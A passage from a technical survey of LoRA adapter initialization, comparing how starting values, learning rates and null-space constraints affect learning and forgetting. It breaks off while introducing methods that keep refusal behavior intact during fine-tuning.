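If both matrices start at zero, both gradients are zero and the adapter learns nothing. One of them has to be nonzero, and BA is zero whichever one it is, but the choice still affects training. In *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) show that the standard start, with A random and B at zero, learned better on average than the reverse. Based on their theory of very wide networks, they attribute this to the larger learning rates that the standard start allows.

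A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs of size about 1. One Adam step of size η can change each entry of Ax by about 4,096η, because 4,096 small changes add up in the same direction. In the reversed start, B's entries already have ordinary size, so η has to be around 1/4,096 to keep the output from jumping. At that rate B hardly changes, and Hayou and colleagues describe it as undertrained. In the standard start, B's entries are only about η after the first step, so the output then changes by about 4,096η², which stays near 1 for η as large as 1/64.

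As a side effect, the larger rate makes the entries of Ax grow to about 64 in this count while BAx stays moderate. Hayou and colleagues call this internal instability. Their proofs cover one adapted layer and one training example, with the same learning rate for both matrices. In earlier experiments, other researchers had found the two starts about equally good, but they may not have tuned the rate for each.

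*Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the two starts under Adam. It also studies a third start, in which both matrices are random. This start is meant to update both matrices from the first step and make training less sensitive to the learning rate.

### Does a random A cause forgetting?

These comparisons measure learning. To preserve old behavior, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, recommend the reversed start. They analyse a network with one hidden layer that learns a first task by ordinary gradient descent. The hidden layer is then frozen, and the network learns a second task through an adapter. Each task has its own output layer, and the first task's output layer stays fixed during the second task, so only changes in the hidden layer can cause forgetting. When the number of inputs is very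 large, a closed set of equations tracks how the adapter overlaps with the network and with both tasks, and predicts the error on each task at every point in training. Simulations with 1,000 inputs closely matched the predictions.

They argue that a random A acts at first as a fixed random filter on the inputs. B learns to use whatever passes through the filter, which disturbs the match between the hidden layer and the first task. If A starts at zero and B doesn't, A has to learn first and acquires directions needed for the second task. This agrees with the example above, in which only the random A changed the old output. Marchetta and colleagues credit the reversed start to Rüdiger and Raschka. Because random values of B made the results vary between runs, they use a regular pattern of ones and zeros that assigns each hidden unit to one row of A.

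The paper makes this argument in an appendix and doesn't test it directly. All of its LoRA curves use the reversed start, so they can't show whether the standard start causes more forgetting.

The stated drawback is slower learning of the second task than under full fine-tuning, because A has to build up its overlap with that task from zero. It's less clear that the reversed start is slower than standard LoRA. In the same equations, a random A has almost no overlap with either task when there are many inputs, so the first gradient of B is also close to zero and the standard start should begin slowly too. With Adam, however, the results of Hayou and colleagues suggest that the reversed start learns less well.

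With the reversed start, LoRA forgets less of the first task than full fine-tuning does if the switch to the second task comes before the hidden units have specialized in particular features of the first. If the switch comes later, LoRA reuses those units and forgets just as much. A higher rank also increases forgetting, even when it no longer improves performance on the second task.

A mask did protect the specialized units. Marchetta and colleagues rank the hidden units' importance by the size of their output weights for the first task, freeze the most important ones and let the adapter change only the rest. They compare forgetting at equal progress on the second task, so that a method doesn't appear to forget less just because it learns slowly. Freezing the most important units reduced forgetting the most, and freezing random ones reduced it less. Freezing the least important units caused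 more forgetting than LoRA without a mask, because it concentrated the update on the units that the first task relied on.

When ResNet-18 was trained on six image tasks in sequence, final average accuracy was 74.5% for full fine-tuning, 75.2% for LoRA and 78.7% for LoRA with a mask. Without a mask, about half of LoRA's update fell on the half of the channels most important to the first task, as expected by chance. These runs also started with A at zero, so starting there did not steer the update away from important channels. The mask depends only on the network's state before the second task, but it constrains every later update.

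### Starting from parts of the weight matrix

Other methods take the adapter's starting values from the pretrained weights. PiSSA trains the principal components of those weights, which Meng and colleagues expect to matter most for the new task. MiLoRA trains the minor components, on the assumption that the model uses them little and would work nearly as well without them.

The earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how the two differ. PiSSA starts with A at roughly (1.22, 1.22). MiLoRA takes the minor component instead, so A is roughly (0.71, −0.71), B holds the same numbers in a column, and the frozen residual weight is the principal component. Suppose the fine-tuning input is (1, 0) and the first output should rise. Full fine-tuning would then change only the top left entry of the matrix. The expression for the first change gives

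- rows (3, 1.5) and (1.5, 0) for PiSSA, and
- rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0) for MiLoRA,

each multiplied by the step size. At the same learning rate, PiSSA therefore learns three times as fast. For a fair comparison, let each take a step that raises the first output by 0.3.

| Old input | Change in outputs, PiSSA | Change in outputs, MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.45, 0.15) | (0.15, −0.15) |
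| (1, −1) | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.45, −0.15) |

MiLoRA disturbs the old behavior less if that behavior depends on inputs like (1, 1), and more if it depends on inputs like (1, −1). We can't tell which from the weight matrix, because its SVD contains no information about the inputs the layer receives. CorDA, covered in the next section, adds that information.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes two further recipes. One of them, OLoRA, uses the QR decomposition, which writes W as a matrix Q with orthogonal columns of unit length times an upper triangular matrix R. B gets the first r columns of Q, and A gets the first r rows of R. For the example matrix and r = 1, B is roughly the column (0.89, 0.45) and A is (2.24, 1.79), so BA has rows (2, 1.6) and (1, 0.8). The adapter now contains the entire first column of W, and in general it contains the first r columns. Unlike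 with the SVD, the part of W that OLoRA puts in the adapter therefore depends on how the layer's inputs happen to be ordered.

LoRA-GA computes the full gradient G on a sample of fine-tuning examples and takes its SVD. A gets the r strongest input directions, and B gets the output directions ranked from r + 1 to 2r. The ranks differ so that, in the expression for the first change, GAᵀA reproduces the r strongest components of the gradient and BBᵀG reproduces the next r. Together they follow full fine-tuning as closely as 2r components allow. The first step also resembles full fine-tuning in its side effects, because the method takes no account of old behavior.

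### Are minor components spare room?

PiSSA and MiLoRA are both based on the premise that the principal components hold what matters most, but PiSSA trains those components and MiLoRA avoids them. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) reject the premise that minor components are noise. They grouped the components of pretrained weights by size and measured each group's Fisher overlap, which indicates how much two tasks are sensitive to the same weights. The overlap between a pretraining text collection and a paraphrase task was highest for the principal components and declined steadily toward the minor ones. Wi and Park conclude that a new task can reuse the principal components as they are, while the minor ones are specific to each task and need to change.

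This supports MiLoRA's choice of components for a different reason. It also suggests a risk, because if both tasks are sensitive to the same principal components, changing those components for one task is likely to affect the other.

Training can move an adapter anywhere, so Wi and Park don't rely on its starting values to keep it among the minor components. Their method, SCLoRA, limits the adapter's singular values at every step to a chosen quantile of the pretrained matrix's singular values. They justify this with a theorem that ties forgetting to the size of the adapter's singular values, but the bound is multiplied by the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. If a behavior depends on only a few directions in weight space, that eigenvalue is close to zero and the bound is almost uninformative. The theorem also ignores the direction of the update, which mattered in the earlier accounts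 of safety.

Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, tested components from all parts of the range. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained Vision Transformer on 11 other image datasets, training 32 neighboring components at a time out of the 768 in each matrix. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, with forgetting measured as the drop in ImageNet accuracy.

| What the adapter starts from | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Drop on ImageNet (points) |
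|---|---|---|
| Largest components (PiSSA) | 93.0% | 8.2 |
| Components from position 128 | 93.1% | 3.0 |
| Components from position 256 | 93.1% | 2.6 |
| Components from position 512 | 93.1% | 2.5 |
| Smallest components (MiLoRA) | 93.0% | 3.4 |
| Standard LoRA | 92.7% | 6.5 |
| OLoRA | 92.0% | 38.2 |

Forgetting was lowest for adapters that started in the middle of the range, and the pattern became clearer with longer training. This is surprising, because deleting a component from the pretrained model did less damage the smaller the component was. But an adapter that starts from the smallest components also changes others as it trains. When Quercia and colleagues expressed the fine-tuned weights in terms of the original components, they found that training either end of the range had also altered the very largest components, more than training the middle had.

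Their evidence from language models is weaker. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics at a deliberately high learning rate, at which some PiSSA and MiLoRA runs failed. PiSSA's average accuracy was 21%, compared with about 43% for the intermediate components, and its forgetting score was about twice as high. At its own lower learning rate, PiSSA reached 39%, and its forgetting score was slightly lower than that of the intermediate components at the high rate (3.26 against at least 3.61). The intermediate components may therefore have done better in this test mostly because they tolerate high learning rates.

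### The learning-rate re-evaluation

A learning rate that suits one set of starting values can be far too low or too high for another, so comparing the two at a single rate can favor either one. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% tuned the learning rate. Forty-six presented results at a fixed rate, and only one varied the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

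They then ran their own comparison of standard LoRA with nine variants. Five change the starting values: PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA and random initialization of both matrices. The other four change the adapter's structure or the optimizer. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, although the Llama runs covered only four variants. The tasks were mathematics, code, common-sense questions and instruction following. For each method, they searched a range of learning rates, testing four values per factor of ten.

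The table shows part of the search for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, with rank 128 and a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 19.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 17.9% | 15.5% |

PiSSA appears to outperform LoRA by more than four points at the lowest learning rate shown and to trail it by about as much at the highest, but their best results differ by only 0.2 points. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods peaked within 0.84 points of one another on mathematics. The gap was 0.43 points on mathematics and 1.75 on code for Llama-2-7B, and 1.81 on mathematics for Llama-2-13B. Small differences by rank remained. On Gemma, PiSSA did worse than LoRA at low ranks and slightly better at high ones, while MiLoRA tended to do the opposite.

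He and colleagues similarly found, in over 3,000 experiments with 20 variants, that standard LoRA matched or beat most of them with suitable settings. LoRA-One, which also starts from the first full gradient, may be an exception. Lee and colleagues note that its paper reported a gain of about two points after a thorough search of learning rates.

To explain why the best learning rates differ, Lee and colleagues estimated the largest curvature of the loss at the starting point, which limits the learning rate, as described in the earlier discussion of sharpness. They did this one layer at a time, using only the adapter's weights. The table compares each start with standard LoRA on Qwen3-0.6B.

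| Start | Largest curvature | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both matrices random | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | 18 times lower |

The adapter's gradients suggest why standard LoRA has the lowest curvature. For one example with squared loss on the layer's output, and no remaining error, the largest curvature is

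‖Ax‖² + ‖x‖²‖B‖²,

where ‖B‖ is the largest singular value of B. The second term is zero when B is zero. With any other start it can be large, because x has thousands of entries. MiLoRA adds little to it, since its B contains only the square roots of small singular values. The same term helps explain why the reversed start needs a low learning rate.

However, curvature at the start only partly explains which learning rates work. The best rates fall less steeply than the curvature rises, and on Llama-2-7B, PiSSA still worked at a high rate (0.0011) at which the other methods collapsed on at least one task. If PiSSA's greater curvature had persisted through training, it should have been the first to fail.

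### Forgetting at tuned learning rates

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the new task but acknowledged that variants could still differ in how much they forget. Li, Lu and Liu tested this in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (October 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, chose the learning rate that worked best for each method on the new task, and repeated every run with three seeds. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's average loss per token on 200 Wikipedia articles, which covers general text but not refusals. The table shows forgetting after training on code, along with accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems.

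| Start | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, rise in loss | Llama, accuracy | Llama, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 52.2% | 0.0016 | 37.0% | 0.0107 |
| MiLoRA | 51.0% | 0.0031 | 37.8% | 0.0226 |
| PiSSA | 52.4% | 0.0043 | 40.5% | 0.0430 |

PiSSA forgot the most on both models, and MiLoRA forgot about twice as much as LoRA. The forgetting was modest in absolute terms, corresponding on Llama to a rise in perplexity of about 4% for PiSSA and about 1% for LoRA. PiSSA also gained the most on Llama in this test, but it scored lowest of the three on a second set of programming problems, so better learning doesn't clearly explain its greater forgetting.

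The learning rate could matter more than the adapter's starting values. On mathematics, the best rate was 0.001 for Qwen's smallest LoRA adapter and 0.00001 for the next size up. The two adapters reached almost the same accuracy (83.1% and 83.2%), but loss on general text rose by 0.0237 with the smallest and 0.0020 with the larger one. At the smallest adapter size, LoRA caused more forgetting than any other method. A developer who chooses the rate by accuracy alone can lose the advantage of good starting values without noticing.

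To allow for this, Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy against forgetting for every rate and adapter size they tried on mathematics. PiSSA never had the best accuracy at a given level of forgetting, whereas LoRA repeatedly did on both models.

These results partly conflict with those of Quercia and colleagues. In their tests on CIFAR-100, LoRA forgot less than PiSSA but more than MiLoRA. Averaged over all 11 image datasets, LoRA forgot more than PiSSA (8.8 points against 6.5). The conflict is hard to attribute to their use of the same learning rate for all the methods, because that should have put PiSSA at a disadvantage. They also trained for up to 200 passes over small image datasets, while Li and colleagues made a single pass over their text. No experiment has yet separated the effect of training length from the effect of model type.

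Li and colleagues also looked for the part of the weight matrix where forgetting occurs. They took each fine-tuned model, restored the directions of its largest, middle or smallest components to their pretrained values, and measured the loss on general text again. Restoring the largest components reduced forgetting the most for every method, but its effect on the new task varied widely. PiSSA lost nearly all its accuracy on mathematics, because what it had learned was in those components. LoRA lost 1 point on Qwen and 27 on Llama, and MiLoRA lost nothing on Qwen and 6 points on Llama.

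The MiLoRA result agrees with the drift that Quercia and colleagues observed. On Llama, restoring the largest components lowered the loss on general text by 0.049, while restoring the smallest, where the adapter had started, lowered it by 0.027. Most of the forgetting that this test could reverse came from components that MiLoRA had left out of the adapter to protect them.

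## Starting adapters in directions that stored knowledge does not use

A developer can find out which inputs a piece of knowledge depends on by running the model on examples of that knowledge and recording each layer's inputs, called activations. An adapter that starts in directions where these activations have only small components should disturb the stored knowledge less than one that starts in directions chosen from the weight matrix alone, as MiLoRA does.

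### Two ways to find the unused directions

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CorDA*, use 256 general-knowledge questions from a dataset called NQ Open. For each layer, the activations form a matrix X with one column per token, and the matrix C = XXᵀ records how strongly they use each direction. CorDA's knowledge-preserving mode then

- takes the SVD of WC, which ranks the components of the layer by how much they matter on the protected questions,
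- multiplies the result by C⁻¹, so that the components add up to W again, and
- puts the r smallest components in the adapter and freezes the rest.

(A second mode, meant for learning, trains the largest components and computes C from the new task.)

In *LoRA-Null*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the SVD of the activations X directly and keep the r input directions with the smallest singular values as the columns of a matrix U. The product WUUᵀ is the part of W that acts only on those directions. They initialize the adapter matrices A and B from the SVD of this product and freeze the residual weight W − BA.

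The earlier matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If every protected activation is a multiple of (1, 0), the unused direction is (0, 1), so LoRA-Null puts the second column of W in the adapter. A starts at about (0, 1.50) and B at about the column (0.67, 1.34). For the input (1, 0), the residual weight alone gives the correct output, (2, 1), and the adapter adds nothing.

CorDA needs an invertible C, so let C have 100 and 1 on its diagonal, which gives the second direction a little use. A then points along (−0.0001, 1), almost the same direction as in LoRA-Null. B points along (−0.45, 0.89), at right angles to the old output (2, 1), so CorDA also starts the adapter away from the outputs that the protected inputs produce. MiLoRA would start A along (1, −1) regardless of the data, so its adapter would respond to (1, 0) from the beginning.

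Yang and colleagues tested whether the smallest components are dispensable by deleting them. Removing the smallest 1,024 from every layer of LLaMA-2-7B hardly changed perplexity on two text collections, provided C was computed from 256 samples of the same collection. Deleting as many components from an ordinary SVD of the weights raised perplexity on one collection to 763. The model can evidently do without the smallest components on protected text, but training changes them rather than deleting them, and the changes can spread to other directions.

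### Activations and weights have different null spaces

In March 2026, Tang, Hu and colleagues argued in *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* that the space in which an adapter starts matters more for preserving knowledge than how close the residual weight stays to the original. They prefer a space based on activations because activations reflect the data and all the earlier layers, while a weight matrix describes only its own layer. They also find that activations have a much lower effective rank than weights. Activations therefore mainly use fewer directions and leave more room for an adapter, whereas a square weight matrix of full rank has no null space.

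Null-LoRA, despite its similar name, uses the null space of the weights. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Null-LoRA*, developed it for BLIP, a model of images and text whose linear layers fall short of full rank by 5% on average. They freeze half of each adapter matrix at null-space vectors, train the other halves, and apply a projector so that the update ΔW always satisfies WᵀΔW = 0. The update can then write only to output directions that W never uses, which gives

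‖(W + ΔW)x‖² = ‖Wx‖² + ‖ΔWx‖².

This preserves the old part of the output but not the whole output. For example, if W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), an update with rows (0, 0) and (5, 0) satisfies the condition. It changes the output for the input (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1, 5), and the 5 may affect later layers. An adapter whose A is orthogonal to the protected activations does not change any part of the output for those activations.

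Zhang and colleagues suggest that their constraint avoids forgetting, but they measured only new tasks. Accuracy on questions about images was 77.5% with null-space vectors in the frozen halves and 77.0% with random ones.

### How training moves A back toward protected inputs

The earlier example with A = (1, −1) showed that an adapter can lose its null-space protection as A moves. A second example shows how much protection remains after training.

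Suppose the protected input is (1, 0), the fine-tuning input is (1, 1), and A starts at (0, 1). Each training step adds a multiple of (1, 1) to A. Suppose also that the layer has one output, B starts at 1, and the output for (1, 1) should rise by 1. After one step of size 0.1, A is (0.1, 1.1) and B is 1.1, so the adapter adds 0.11 to the output for (1, 0). If A is frozen, the adapter adds nothing to that output, however long B trains.

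The table shows how far the protected output has risen once training with very small steps has raised the new output by 1.

| Method | Rise in the protected output |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.50 |
| A starts at (0, 1), B at 1 | 0.35 |
| A starts at (0, 1), B at 0 | 0.15 |
| A starts at (0, 3), B at 0 | 0.006 |
| A frozen at (0, 1) | 0 |

Starting A in the right direction removes only 30% of the side effect when B starts at 1. Starting B at zero helps because the gradient of A contains B as a factor, so A hardly moves at first. If A is also large, B needs to change only slightly to fit the new example, and the result is close to freezing A. A suitable starting scale could therefore replace most of the constraint in this example, although a large A also increases the curvature, which requires a lower learning rate. CorDA and LoRA-Null don't use this option because both take a nonzero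 B from the pretrained weights.

If A is frozen, an adapter that reads only the direction (0, 1) can learn from an example whose input is (1, 1), but not from a new one whose input is (1, 0).

Tang and colleagues' LoRA-Null-v1 trains both A and B, while their LoRA-Null-v2 freezes A and trains only B. Their guarantee that outputs on the protected examples stay approximately the same applies only to v2. The reasoning goes layer by layer. If the first layer's outputs on those examples don't change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the network.

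The guarantee is approximate because real activations rarely leave a direction completely unused. For example, 256 questions of 20 tokens each would produce 5,120 activation vectors, more than the 4,096 inputs of most layers in LLaMA-2-7B. LoRA-Null therefore takes the r least-used directions, where r is the adapter's rank, and the small errors this leaves can accumulate from layer to layer. A higher rank gives the adapter more capacity but also includes directions that the protected knowledge uses more.

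### Results for the two versions of LoRA-Null

Tang and colleagues tested both versions on four Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, again using 256 examples from NQ Open as protected data. They measured retained knowledge as the share of general-knowledge questions a model answered with exactly the expected words. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B after training on 100,000 mathematics examples. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

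| Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.5% | 18.8% | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.6% | 3.2% | 50.6% | 7.5% |
| LoRA | 46.0% | 1.2% | 43.0% | 6.3% |
| PiSSA | 43.7% | 2.3% | 51.7% | 7.6% |
| MiLoRA | 47.0% | 3.7% | 41.5% | 6.2% |
| CorDA | 49.0% | 7.2% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| LoRA-Null-v1 | 50.0% | 8.0% | 44.4% | 8.8% |
| LoRA-Null-v2, rank 128 | 51.0% | 9.8% | 39.7% | 5.8% |
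| LoRA-Null-v2, rank 235 | 51.2% | 9.7% | 45.0% | 6.3% |

All the other adapters have rank 128. At that rank, freezing A retained one more point on TriviaQA and almost two more on NQ Open, but it lowered the scores on GSM8K by about five points and on MATH by about three. Raising the rank to 235, which gives v2 as many trainable parameters as the other adapters, recovered the GSM8K loss but little of the MATH loss. Even the best method lost nearly half of the original score on NQ Open.

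The benefit varied across the other models. When LLaMA-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on mathematics, its TriviaQA score fell from 50.8% to 43.6% with LoRA, but only to 49.0% with v1 and 50.2% with v2 at rank 128. LLaMA-3-8B lost less than three points on the same test with LoRA, so there was little loss to prevent.

Training LLaMA-3.1-8B on code gave the clearest evidence that the benefit of a good starting point can fade during training. At rank 128, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.5% with LoRA, 53.9% with v1 and 57.8% with v2. v1, which starts in the null space but leaves A free to change, therefore retained less than ordinary LoRA. However, it also learned more, solving 49.9% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with about 41% for both LoRA and v2.

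### Constraints that last through training

Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, also constrain the adapter permanently, but they protect the principal components of the weights instead of measured activations. They place the adapter between two projectors:

ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ)BA(I − VₖVₖᵀ).

Here Vₖ and Uₖ contain the input and output directions of the k largest components. The projector on the right stops the adapter from reading those input directions, and the one on the left stops it from writing to those output directions. Xiong and Xie prove that the k components therefore keep their directions and singular values exactly.

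OPLoRA's proof doesn't guarantee that the model's answers stay the same. With k = 1 and a weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the update has to be a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The input (1, 1) still produces (3, 3), but the output for (1, 0) can change by any multiple of (1, −1), so OPLoRA doesn't protect stored knowledge that depends on that input.

Xiong and Xie fine-tuned two models and tested each on three subjects outside its training data. The table shows the average score over the three tests.

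| Model and training data | LoRA | LoRA-Null | OPLoRA, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, common sense | 30.8% | 27.0% | 31.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 50.9% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, code | 56.1% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 49.5% | 36.7% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 61.0% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 60.3% | 59.6% | 60.7% |

OPLoRA beat LoRA every time, but usually by less than a point. The largest gain, two points, came mostly from one set of easy science questions. Xiong and Xie don't report scores from before fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much LoRA forgot or what share of that loss OPLoRA prevented.

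LaLoRA uses a penalty, which resists harmful changes without ruling them out. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, add the term

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

to the training loss. Each θᵢ is one adapter weight, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and Fᵢ is its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, estimated from examples of the old tasks. Weights that strongly affect the old answers are expensive to change, and the others can move almost freely.

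They trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and measured old ability as average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. They chose one value of λ mainly for learning and another for retention, and did the same for a penalty that treats all adapter weights equally.

| Method | Old tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| MiLoRA | 62.3% | 24.2% |
| Plain penalty, chosen for learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
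| LaLoRA, chosen for learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Plain penalty, chosen for retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, chosen for retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |

A plain penalty provides nearly all the benefit when the developer wants the model to learn as much as possible, but curvature matters when the developer wants more protection. In that case, LaLoRA retained four points more than LoRA and lost less than one point on GSM8K, while the plain penalty lost more than six.

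Sliwa and colleagues estimated F with data from the same three tests, which may have favored LaLoRA. But when they used data from only one test, either a set of pronoun puzzles or the science questions, forgetting still decreased on all three. The data used to estimate F therefore doesn't have to match each test closely.

LaLoRA's penalty also depends on the adapter's starting values, because Sliwa and colleagues measure F there. When B is zero, changing A does not change the output, so F is zero for all of A and the diagonal penalty restrains only B. If A also started orthogonal to all the protected inputs, F would be zero for B too. Adding the penalty to a null-space start with B at zero would therefore not stop A from drifting, unless the developer measured F again later in training.

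### When forgetting should be small

Under certain conditions, LoRA should forget little even without a special starting point. In *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, Xu, Min and colleagues (2026) analyse a linear classifier whose old and new inputs are nearly orthogonal. They define forgetting as the drop in the classifier's normalized margin on the old data. The normalized margin is the smallest gap on any example between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, divided by the overall size of the weights.

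Let γ be the original normalized margin, ρ the size of the pretrained weights and Θ the size of the adapter product BA. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal and the new task has the same classes as the old one, then

forgetting = γ(1 − ρ/√(ρ² + Θ²)).

An adapter a tenth as large as the pretrained weights lowers the normalized margin by about 0.5%, and one of equal size lowers it by 29%. The margin falls only because the total weights are larger. The scores on old examples don't change in this case, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. If the inputs overlap slightly, however, the adapter does change the old scores, and a larger adapter can change them more.

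Forgetting should therefore be small when old and new inputs are close to orthogonal and the adapter is small compared with the pretrained weights. Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on classifiers trained on the frozen features of image models, and the best penalty strength matched the predicted one. Their language model experiments are about merging several adapters, so they don't test the forgetting formula.

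The theory describes the best solution under a penalty on the size of A and B. This solution does not depend on the adapter's starting values, which is a problem for null-space starts. In the example with protected input (1, 0) and fine-tuning input (1, 1), the penalty favors an A that is a multiple of (1, 1), even if A starts at (0, 1). With enough training, the protected output would rise by half as much as the new one, as it does under full fine-tuning. Ordinary weight decay also pulls A and B toward zero, so it could gradually erase the benefit of the start. It would also shrink the part of W that CorDA and LoRA-Null move into the adapter. Tang and colleagues trained without weight decay.

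### Where the gains come from

CorDA's experiments best isolate the effect of the starting values, because Yang and colleagues varied only the protected data. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B after training on mathematics. Without protected data, the adapter starts from the smallest components of W, as in MiLoRA.

| Protected data | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 4.2% | 43.3% |
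| Wikipedia text | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.0% |
| TriviaQA questions | 44.6% | 8.9% | 44.8% |
| NQ Open questions | 44.3% | 9.4% | 44.6% |
| Standard LoRA, for comparison | 44.2% | 1.9% | 42.7% |

None of the adapters in the first four rows has a lasting constraint on A, so the differences among them come from their initial values. About half of the gain on NQ Open came from using Wikipedia text, and most of the rest came from using questions of any kind. Choosing questions from the same dataset as the test added only half a point. Compared with standard LoRA, these starts clearly helped only on NQ Open. On TriviaQA, standard LoRA did about as well as the best of them, even the one that used TriviaQA questions.

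CorDA's advantage over LoRA was smaller in newer models. After training on mathematics, LLaMA-3-8B's NQ Open score fell from 13.4% to 9.6% with CorDA and 8.8% with LoRA. Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 12.9% to 10.2% with CorDA and 9.3% with LoRA.

Some of the measured retention may reflect how a model words its answers rather than what it knows. When Tang and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on instruction data, its NQ Open score rose from 13.8% to 18.0%, while its TriviaQA score fell from 63.3% to 55.4%. The model is unlikely to have learned many of the NQ Open facts from instruction data, so the rise probably reflects a change in wording. Similarly, a model trained on mathematics may lose points because it no longer answers in a few words. A start based on short questions could preserve short answers without preserving more facts, and a recovery test could distinguish retained knowledge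 from retained answer style.

Freezing A can also reduce forgetting when A is not initialized from a null space. Tang and colleagues included LoRA-FA in their comparison, which freezes a random A and trains B from zero. The table compares LoRA-FA with LoRA-Null-v2 at rank 128. New-task accuracy means accuracy on GSM8K after training on mathematics and on HumanEval after training on code.

| Model and training data | TriviaQA, random A | TriviaQA, null-space A | New task, random A | New task, null-space A |
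|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, mathematics | 45.0% | 51.0% | 35.6% | 39.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, code | 62.8% | 61.8% | 40.4% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, mathematics | 60.2% | 59.3% | 70.5% | 72.7% |

On LLaMA-2-7B, a frozen random A retained no more on TriviaQA than ordinary LoRA, so v2's advantage there comes from its starting values together with the freeze. On the two newer models, the frozen random A retained slightly more than the null-space A and learned less. We can't credit v2's retention to the null space there, because restricting what the adapter can learn with a frozen random A protected the old knowledge at least as well.

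The learning rate complicates all of these comparisons. Tang and colleagues used 0.00002 for every method, but in the earlier re-evaluation of learning rates, standard LoRA often learned too slowly at that rate. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* argues that SVD-based starting points help mainly by making updates larger, which a higher learning rate can also do. Larger updates could explain why LoRA-Null-v1 learned more mathematics than LoRA, but they don't easily explain its better retention on LLaMA-2-7B, since larger updates would normally cause more forgetting.

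Xiong and Xie used learning rates at least ten times higher, between 0.0002 and 0.0003, and LoRA-Null's advantage mostly disappeared. After common-sense training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 58.6% of a set of programming problems with LoRA but 19.8% with LoRA-Null. The rate was probably too high for adapters that start with a nonzero B. With PiSSA, LLaMA-2-7B failed even on the common-sense tasks it was trained for, scoring 28.3% on a test where guessing gives 25%. Neither group tuned the rate for each method, so their results don't show how much pretrained knowledge a null-space start would retain compared with LoRA when both learn the new task equally well.

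## Starting adapters away from safety behavior

CorDA and LoRA-Null start adapters in directions that the model hardly uses for stored facts. A developer can apply the same idea to refusals by recording activations on harmful requests instead of general-knowledge questions. SC-LoRA only sets the adapter's starting values, while SaLoRA and GuardSpace also add a fixed matrix that limits the adapter throughout training. Experiments with these methods help show how well the starting values alone protect refusals.

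### Choosing output directions in SC-LoRA

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, look for directions in a layer's output that are strong on the new task and weak on safety data. They run the model on 256 examples of the new task and on 256 harmful questions paired with refusals, and record each layer's outputs. They then score every possible set S of r output directions with the reward

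R(S) = (1 − β) E‖Π_S h₊‖² − β E‖Π_S h₋‖².

Here h₊ is an output on the new task, h₋ is an output on the safety data, Π_S keeps only the part of an output that lies in S, and E is an average over examples. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight safety gets.

The best set comes from the difference of two covariance matrices,

ΔCov = (1 − β) E[h₊h₊ᵀ] − β E[h₋h₋ᵀ].

Its r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues become the columns of a matrix Q. The adapter starts at B = Q and A = QᵀW, and the residual weight is W − QQᵀW.

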